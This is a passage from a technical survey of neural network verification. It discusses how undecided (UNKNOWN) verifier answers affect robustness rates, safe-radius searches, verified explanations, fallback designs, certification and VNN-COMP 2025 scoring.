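|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe radius for 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 seconds | 233.5 seconds | 1.35 times | 160, then 185 with reuse |
| 491 spacecraft-docking queries, with input splits | 84.1 seconds | 43.9 seconds | 1.92 times | 489, then 491 with reuse |

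Most of the conflicts Marabou recorded were never useful. In the safe-radius task, it recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but they closed a case or fixed a neuron only about 8 times. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels that guarantees a traffic-sign classification, only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could inherit. Reusing conflicts for those images made the final set about 0.5% smaller.

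In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reuse more of the previous search. Their September 2026 experiments used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver for mixed-integer programs. With a warm start, SYMPHONY begins from the search tree of an earlier query and can also reuse cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. They compared this with SYMPHONY without the earlier information on three small MNIST networks, with a one-hour limit.

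Warm starts cut the average time by 89% to 97%, depending on the network, when both queries were UNSAT and differed only in the radius. On the smallest network, the average fell from 538 to 16 seconds. Starting from a different image cut the time by about 85% on average, and starting from a different network cut it by 64%. When both queries were SAT, however, the average rose from 142 to 731 seconds. Bosman and colleagues state that warm starts solved 300 of the 474 queries that had timed out, but the counts in their results table add up to 255.

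These gains are much larger than those from learned conflicts, but the baseline is weaker. Bosman and colleagues say it isn't state of the art, and SYMPHONY lacks a verifier's bound propagation and attacks. The savings assume the user needs the answer to the first query anyway. Reuse can also threaten soundness, because inequalities derived for one region or network may be false for another. A solver that kept them without checking could wrongly return UNSAT.

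### Cheap stages first

Many queries need no search at all. A staged verifier first tries an attack, then a quick bound, and searches only if both fail. A stage that takes time t and settles a share p of the queries it receives saves time if

t < p · S,

where S is the average time that the later stages would have spent on the settled queries. If an attack takes 0.1 seconds and settles 5% of queries that would otherwise take 10 seconds each, it saves 0.5 seconds per query on average, five times what it costs.

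The share that each stage settles depends strongly on the network. Wang and colleagues reported how many of 1,000 images plain CROWN verified, how many β-CROWN verified with branch and bound, and how many survived a PGD attack. Subtracting these figures gives a breakdown by stage as of 2021:

| Network | Misclassified or attacked | Proved by CROWN alone | Proved only by β-CROWN with search | Undecided |
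|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 26.8% | 15.8% | 56.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 19.6% | 71.1% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 45.0% | 42.1% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 75.2% | 24.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The fast stages settled almost all of the images for the ResNet but fewer than half for MNIST ConvSmall. The first column includes images that the network misclassified before any attack.

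More recent figures also vary. In the DRG-BaB experiments, the median number of branches on MNIST ConvBig was 0 for every splitting rule, so about half or more of those queries needed no search. On CIFAR-10 Deep, the median was 0 with DRG-BaB and 1 with BaBSR's rule. Since the first check doesn't depend on the splitting rule, it probably settled close to half of the queries. In the spacecraft-docking experiment, Marabou solved 189 of the 680 initial queries (28%) without splitting the input region. Its first attempt was limited to 5 seconds, but it could split neurons during that time.

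*Goose* (Scott, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses a more flexible form of staging, choosing among 14 solver configurations that include attacks, quick bounds and exact solvers. A trained neural network predicts how long each will take and which parts of the query are most likely to be SAT. Goose divides a short time limit among the solvers according to these predictions and, if the query remains undecided, tries again with a longer limit. If the limit doubles in every round, all earlier rounds together take less time than the last one.

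On more than 800 queries from the 2021 competition, Goose's total PAR-2 score was 47.3% lower than that of the winner, α,β-CROWN (42,917 against 81,456). PAR-2 adds up the running time of each solved query and twice the time limit for each unsolved one, so lower is better. Scott and colleagues report that incomplete solvers were particularly effective in the first round and that PGD worked extremely well on SAT queries. But the score reflects the whole tool, including its choice of solvers, so it doesn't show how much staging contributed.

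### Hardware and engineering

One could object that these gains come from graphics processors and careful programming, and have little to do with accepting UNKNOWN. *Fast and Complete* provides a partial test, because it measured its two main components separately. The table gives the speed relative to BaBSR, so a value below 1 means slower:

| Version | Base network, easy queries | Wide network | Deep network |
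|---|---|---|---|
| batches of cases, slopes not optimised | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| optimised slopes, one split at a time | 5.6 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| both | 44 | 8.9 | 35 |

All three versions ran on the same graphics processor. Running many fast checks in parallel did not help while the bounds were too loose, but once the bounds were good enough, it made the tool another two to eight times faster. In a further test without a graphics processor, the tool was far slower but still much faster than BaBSR on a single processor core. Hardware therefore explains a large part of the gain but not all of it.

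Competition results can't separate these causes, because they rank whole tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that limit some unfair advantages. Tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and participants had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. Good engineering still affects the ranking, as it affected RobLight's ablation, where stored values saved considerable time on a single processor thread.

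The objection is right that accepting UNKNOWN doesn't explain why *Fast and Complete* beat BaBSR, because BaBSR's linear programs also leave cases undecided, as do the relaxations inside Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers. A fairer comparison is with a method that allows no undecided checks and solves a linear program for every combination of active and inactive neurons. *Fast and Complete* averaged 2,589 branches on easy queries, enough to cover every combination of only 11 neurons, and the network has 3,172. Many of those neurons are stable, but even 30 unstable ones would give about a billion combinations.

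Checks that may answer UNKNOWN also make better use of a graphics processor, which works best when it performs the same short calculation on hundreds of cases at once. *Fast and Complete* and β-CROWN can stop after a few gradient steps because every intermediate bound is valid, and the search can split any case that remains undecided. If each check had to reach a definite answer, the hardest case in a batch could delay all the others.

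## When a final "unknown" is acceptable

When a search runs out of time, its query stays undecided. A final UNKNOWN is acceptable if treating it as the worse of the two answers keeps the conclusion true and only makes it less precise.

Which answer is worse depends on the conclusion. SAT is worse for the claim that at least 70% of some inputs are robust, because it lowers the count of robust inputs, while UNSAT is worse for the claim that an attacker can succeed on at least 20% of them. The test fails if neither answer can safely replace UNKNOWN, or if an UNKNOWN does more harm than making the result less precise, for example because a system has no safe way to act without the network.

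### Robustness rates

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 test images, proves 700 robust, finds attacks on 200 and leaves 100 undecided. The true robustness rate for these images is between 70%, if all the undecided images are attackable, and 80%, if all are robust.

If the images are a random sample, estimating the rate for all images of the same kind adds sampling error, which widens the interval to about 67% to 83% at 95% confidence. Ten times as many images would reduce the sampling error to less than one percentage point on each side, but the ten-point gap would remain if the verifier still left a tenth of the images undecided.

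Tjeng and colleagues published such limits for the adversarial error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies as they are or after a permitted change. The table covers MNIST networks and changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. The earlier lower limits come from PGD attacks, and the earlier upper limits come from the best certificates then available. Tjeng and colleagues computed the new limits with their mixed-integer solver, allowing up to 20 minutes of solving time per image.

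| Network and training | Earlier limits on error | New limits on error | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| large convolutional, certified training | 2.62% to 4.45% | 2.73% to 2.74% | 0.01% |
| small convolutional, certified training | 4.11% to 5.82% | 4.38% exactly | none |
| small convolutional, trained on attacks | at least 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | 3.00% |
| two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 9.03% to 15.41% | 9.74% exactly | none |
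| one hidden layer, certified training | 11.51% to 34.77% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 16.45% |

The earlier limits for the first two networks overlapped, so they could not show which network was more robust. The new limits show that the large network is more robust.

The ranking of the two small convolutional networks remains open because 4.38% lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. Treating every UNKNOWN as an attack would make the network trained on attacks look worse, but it may only be harder to verify. The two networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on attacks averaged 546 unstable neurons per image and the other averaged 121. Ranking networks by proved robustness can therefore put them in the wrong order even though each proved rate is a correct lower bound.

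Users can narrow an interval by combining several solvers' answers. For the last network in the table, an older verifier had certified 372 images on which the mixed-integer solver ran out of time. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so adding these certificates lowers the upper limit on the error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

#### Reporting only the decided queries

Some reports leave out the undecided queries. In the example with 1,000 images, 700 of the 900 decided images are robust, or 78%. This figure always lies within the correct interval, but it doesn't show how wide that interval is. If a verifier proved 700 images robust and found no attacks, the figure would be 100%, even if the other 300 images were all attackable.

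The undecided images also probably differ from the decided ones. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is far more likely to miss an attack when the smallest harmful change is close to the permitted limit. Borderline images are therefore more likely to remain undecided. For the last network in the table, 17.2% of the decided images are misclassified or attackable, but the share among all images could be as high as 30.8%, or 27.1% with the additional certificates. Readers can work out this interval if a report gives all three counts and the time limit.

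### Searching for the largest safe change

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which no change of size up to ε alters the network's label. An UNSAT answer at one radius also holds for every smaller radius, and a SAT answer holds for every larger one. The largest radius with an UNSAT answer is therefore a lower bound on the maximal safe radius, and the smallest radius with a SAT answer is an upper bound.

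With an exact solver, a binary search finds the radius to any desired precision. A partial solver needs two searches, one for each limit. Suppose it proves robustness up to 0.05, finds attacks from 0.12 upwards, and returns UNKNOWN in between. Both searches start with the range from 0 to 0.2:

| Step | Search for the lower limit (UNKNOWN counts as SAT) | Search for the upper limit (UNKNOWN counts as UNSAT) |
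|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1: UNKNOWN | 0.1: UNKNOWN |
| 2 | 0.05: UNSAT | 0.15: SAT |
| 3 | 0.075: UNKNOWN | 0.125: SAT |
| 4 | 0.0625: UNKNOWN | 0.1125: UNKNOWN |

The searches close in on 0.05 and 0.12, and the true radius lies between them. A program that ran only the search for the lower limit might report 0.05 as the radius. If the true radius were 0.1, that would understate it by half. Tjeng and colleagues found larger gaps on small MNIST networks, where the best lower limit from fast methods was less than half the true value.

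Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that can stop at any time and still give upper and lower limits. It models the attack as a game in which one player selects features of an image and the other changes them. One search algorithm finds upper limits by looking for successful attacks, and another computes lower limits. The guarantee requires a valid bound on how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

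The remaining gap matters only if the requirement falls inside it. If the network must tolerate changes of up to 0.04, a proved limit of 0.05 is enough. If it must tolerate changes of up to 0.15, the attack at 0.12 shows that it fails. A requirement of 0.08 is still undecided. Rejecting the network is then the cautious choice, though the network may meet the requirement.

### Probabilities

A user may ask how likely a violation is, rather than whether any exists. *ApproxDPNL* handles this question for combinations of discrete facts by treating the probability of the undecided cases as the possible error. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) develops a branch-and-bound algorithm for probabilistic questions about neural networks.

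The absolute-value network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how undecided regions limit the error. Let x be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and let a violation mean that y is above 0.7. The true probability of a violation is 30%. The search cuts the range at 0 and then keeps halving the undecided pieces. Interval arithmetic determines whether all inputs in a piece violate the property or none do. The two sides of 0 are mirror images, so the table gives only the distance from 0:

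| Width of the newest pieces | Undecided distances from 0 | Lower limit on the probability | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.0625 | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 25% | 31.25% |
| 0.03125 | 0.6875 to about 0.719 | about 28.1% | 31.25% |

On each side, the piece that contains the distance 0.7 includes both violating and harmless inputs, so UNKNOWN is the correct answer for it. But the probability of the undecided pieces halves in each round, so the search can reach any desired precision above zero.

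More inputs make this much slower. If the region has d inputs and the search cuts it into small cubes, halving their sides produces about 2^(d−1) times as many cubes on the boundary between violating and harmless inputs, but only halves the total probability of those cubes. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, each halving of the error would take about 16 times as many boundary cubes.

Treating undecided regions as violations gives a safe upper limit on the probability of a violation, but that limit may be useless for rare events. If a system may fail at most once in a million uses, an undecided region with a probability of 3% makes the limit too high to show that the system meets the requirement. The limit also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, so it gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the input and needs only one violation.

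### Explanations

A verifier can also help explain a prediction by identifying the input features that determine it. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines a robust explanation as a set of features sufficient for the prediction. If these features keep their values, no permitted change to the others alters the label.

VeriX goes through the features one by one, starting with none marked as irrelevant. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether changing that feature together with those already marked irrelevant could alter the label. If the verifier returns UNSAT, VeriX marks the feature as irrelevant. If it returns SAT or UNKNOWN, the feature stays in the explanation.

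Treating UNKNOWN as the worse answer keeps the explanation sufficient. Wu and colleagues prove that a sound verifier is enough to guarantee this. If the verifier is also complete, no feature in the explanation is superfluous, though a different order of checks might produce a smaller explanation.

They compared the exact solver Marabou with DeepPoly's bound propagation, which does no search. One set of images showed handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other traffic signs (GTSRB):

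| Images and permitted change | Verifier | Average pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 5% | Marabou | 180.6 | 175 seconds |
| digits, 5% | DeepPoly | 330.8 | 106 seconds |
| traffic signs, 0.5% | Marabou | 357.0 | 854 seconds |
| traffic signs, 0.5% | DeepPoly | 385.2 | 858 seconds |

Accepting more UNKNOWN answers made the explanations for digits 83% larger and saved 39% of the time, while those for traffic signs grew by 8% with no time saved. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller difference for traffic signs to the smaller permitted change, which bound propagation can often handle without a search. Marabou was limited to 300 seconds per check, so its explanations could also contain undecided pixels.

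The order of the checks also affects the size of the explanations. These results come from starting with the pixels to which the prediction is least sensitive. With a random order, Marabou's explanations for digits grew from 180.6 to 294.2 pixels, almost as large as DeepPoly's with the sensitivity-based order.

#### Separating undecided features

Treating UNKNOWN as SAT is not acceptable if we then conclude that every feature in the explanation matters. A SAT answer comes with a counterexample showing that changing the feature along with the irrelevant ones can change the label, while an UNKNOWN answer provides no such evidence.

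On large networks, this can affect the whole explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and allowed 60 seconds per query. The standard procedure found no counterexamples, even after several hours per image, so every pixel in those explanations was included because the verifier had failed to reach an answer.

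Their tool, FaVeX, divides the features into those proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample and those left undecided. It also lets the undecided features change in later queries. This gives the verifier a larger region in which to find attacks, and FaVeX did find counterexamples on the large networks. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small medical classifier that has nine input features:

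| Feature | Standard procedure | FaVeX's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | undecided | undecided |
| 8 | irrelevant | counterexample |
| 9 | undecided | counterexample |

The explanation grows from three features to four, but three of the four now have a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues consider the larger explanation more informative because it separates decisive features from undecided ones.

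The label "counterexample" needs some care for feature 8. The standard procedure proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can all change without altering the prediction, so the counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7. It therefore shows that the combination matters, not feature 8 alone.

The example also conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which requires the verifier to fail whenever one more feature is added to the irrelevant ones. The standard procedure had already succeeded with feature 8. The main guarantee still holds, because features 1 to 5 can change freely while the other four stay fixed.

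### Operation with a fallback

A system can remain safe despite UNKNOWN answers if it doesn't rely on the network in the undecided regions. Before deployment, developers divide the possible inputs into regions and run the solver on each one. The system then uses the network where the answer is UNSAT and a fallback everywhere else.

Developers trained the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks to approximate a large lookup table of advisories, so the table is a natural fallback. A hybrid design could keep the table entries for the unproved regions and use the networks for the rest. Suppose that of 10,000 regions, 9,400 are UNSAT, 100 are SAT and 500 are UNKNOWN. The system would need the table for 600 regions. If all 500 undecided regions were safe, it would store entries for six times as many regions as necessary, but its advisories would be no less safe.

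This argument holds only if the fallback satisfies the property in the regions it covers. The system must also reliably identify which region the current input is in, even if its sensors are slightly inaccurate. Finally, switching between the network and the fallback must be safe, because a sequence of advisories can be dangerous even if each one is acceptable alone.

An image classifier can use a similar rule at run time. When an image arrives, a verifier checks whether any image within distance ε of it would receive a different label. If the answer is UNSAT, an attacker who changed the image by at most ε can't have changed its label, because the original image lies within the checked region. If the answer is SAT or UNKNOWN, the system passes the image to a person.

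Here, reviewing UNKNOWN cases takes time and labour. Ordinary tests may also underestimate the number of these cases, because an attacker could send images that are hard to verify and so overload the reviewers.

Some systems have no adequate fallback. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of an image in which changing one pixel makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. Treating an undecided light as red can also cause an accident, because the car may brake unexpectedly. If neither red nor green is a safe default, a final "unknown" is not acceptable, and the developers need a different network or a different source of information.

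### Approval of safety-critical systems

One objection is that safety-critical systems need definite answers. The aerospace company Collins Aerospace contributed a set of test queries to the 2025 neural network verification competition. Its description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, says that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to gain approval from certification authorities. Collins also considers checking a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions, which an UNKNOWN answer doesn't show.

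The objection holds for regions where the system has to rely on the network. An undecided query there leaves a gap in the safety argument, and years of testing without a failure would not amount to a proof. But the safety argument requires adequate evidence for every situation in which the network will operate, not a definite answer to every query that someone has tried.

Developers can therefore narrow the claim. The Collins queries concern networks that estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft components. Some of these queries test whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. If a verifier proved stability for changes of up to 20% and returned UNKNOWN for 40%, the developers could claim stability only up to 20%. Approval would then depend on whether real sensor errors stay within that limit.

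Waiting for a definite answer may also be impractical. The developers of CORA, another verifier, note that a single query can take several days, which they find hard to justify, particularly in safety-critical settings. Training a network that is easier to verify may be a better use of the time.

A definite answer is not sufficient evidence either, since rounding or a bug in the solver can produce a false UNSAT. Kaulen and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring competition solvers to back UNSAT answers with proofs that an independent program could check. Such a proof for a limited region may be more useful in an approval process than an unchecked answer for a larger one.

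### How the competition scores "unknown"

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for UNKNOWN, a timeout or a program error, and −150 points for a wrong answer. If a tool guesses with probability p of being right, its expected score is

10·p − 150·(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or 93.75%. A tool that is less certain does better by returning UNKNOWN.

The 2025 results show what happens when a tool guesses instead of answering "unknown". SobolBox samples inputs, looks for extreme outputs and may answer UNSAT without a proof. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The table gives the main-track results. Each of the 16 benchmarks contributed up to 100 points, so tools that entered fewer benchmarks had fewer chances to score.

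| Tool | Total score | Correct SAT | Correct UNSAT | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,055 | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,018 | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 946 | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 354 | 747 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 786 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 317 | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |

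The last column comes from a second evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer but not on another, so they repeated the scoring with a tolerance of 0.000001 when checking whether an output violates the property. This made more counterexamples valid and turned some UNSAT answers from correct to wrong. Missing counterexamples also count as wrong answers in both columns.

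For SobolBox, 382 answers changed in this way. The share of its definite answers that counted as correct fell from 96% to 71%, which took it from above the break-even point to far below it. Some of these answers may still be true in exact arithmetic, because an output within the tolerance doesn't necessarily violate the property, but SobolBox had no proof that they were.

The penalty seems to be weaker in practice than one would expect from the rules. Changing 382 answers from correct to wrong removes 61,120 raw points, which should lower a total score by more than 200 points even after the organisers scale each benchmark to a maximum of 100. SobolBox's total fell by only 64, probably because the organisers don't let a tool's score on a benchmark fall below zero. If so, once a tool's score on a benchmark reaches zero, further wrong answers on that benchmark don't lower its total.

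The organisers also include benchmarks with known answers, such as SoundnessBench. Every query in it has a counterexample, but the designers made some of the counterexamples hard for standard attacks to find. A tool that treats a failed attack as evidence of safety will give wrong answers on those queries, whereas one that returns UNKNOWN is not penalised.

The competition's success rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the designers of some benchmarks select queries by difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the designers removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. For a vision transformer benchmark, they also removed those on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The remaining queries are useful for comparing advanced tools, but a random sample of images would probably produce fewer UNKNOWN answers.

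### When to stop

The last few queries can take up most of an exact solver's running time. In Tjeng and colleagues' table, verifying the network with one hidden layer took an average of 312 seconds per image. If the 16.45% of images left undecided each used the full 1,200 seconds, they account for about 197 seconds of that average, so almost two thirds of the computation produced no answer.

Whether to keep working on an "unknown" query depends on how the user will combine the answers. For a robustness rate over 1,000 images, each additional answer, SAT or UNSAT, narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds by 0.1 percentage points, so it makes sense to spend the time on the queries most likely to finish soon. If a proof needs every region to be UNSAT, proving 99 of 100 isn't enough, so one region that looks hopeless may be a reason to stop work on all of them.

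FaVeX varies its time limits according to whether an UNKNOWN would be final. It first tests whether a whole group of features is irrelevant, an idea it shares with VeriX+, the method of *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). If the result for a group is UNKNOWN, FaVeX can still split the group in half and test the halves, so it gives group queries a tenth of the normal time. It gives single-feature queries the full time because an UNKNOWN there would be final.

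A program can also predict which queries are worth continuing, much as Goose predicts how long each of its solvers will take. These predictions don't need a verifier's guarantees, because a wrong prediction doesn't cause a false answer. It may waste time or lead the program to return UNKNOWN for a query that it could have solved.

The 2025 competition awarded no bonus for speed, so a tool could use its full time limit on every query without losing points. The organisers allow at most six hours per benchmark, which left 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, although some of these had originally taken days. An UNKNOWN after 116 seconds is therefore acceptable in the competition, but a developer who needs the answer for a real aircraft may have good reason to let the solver run longer.
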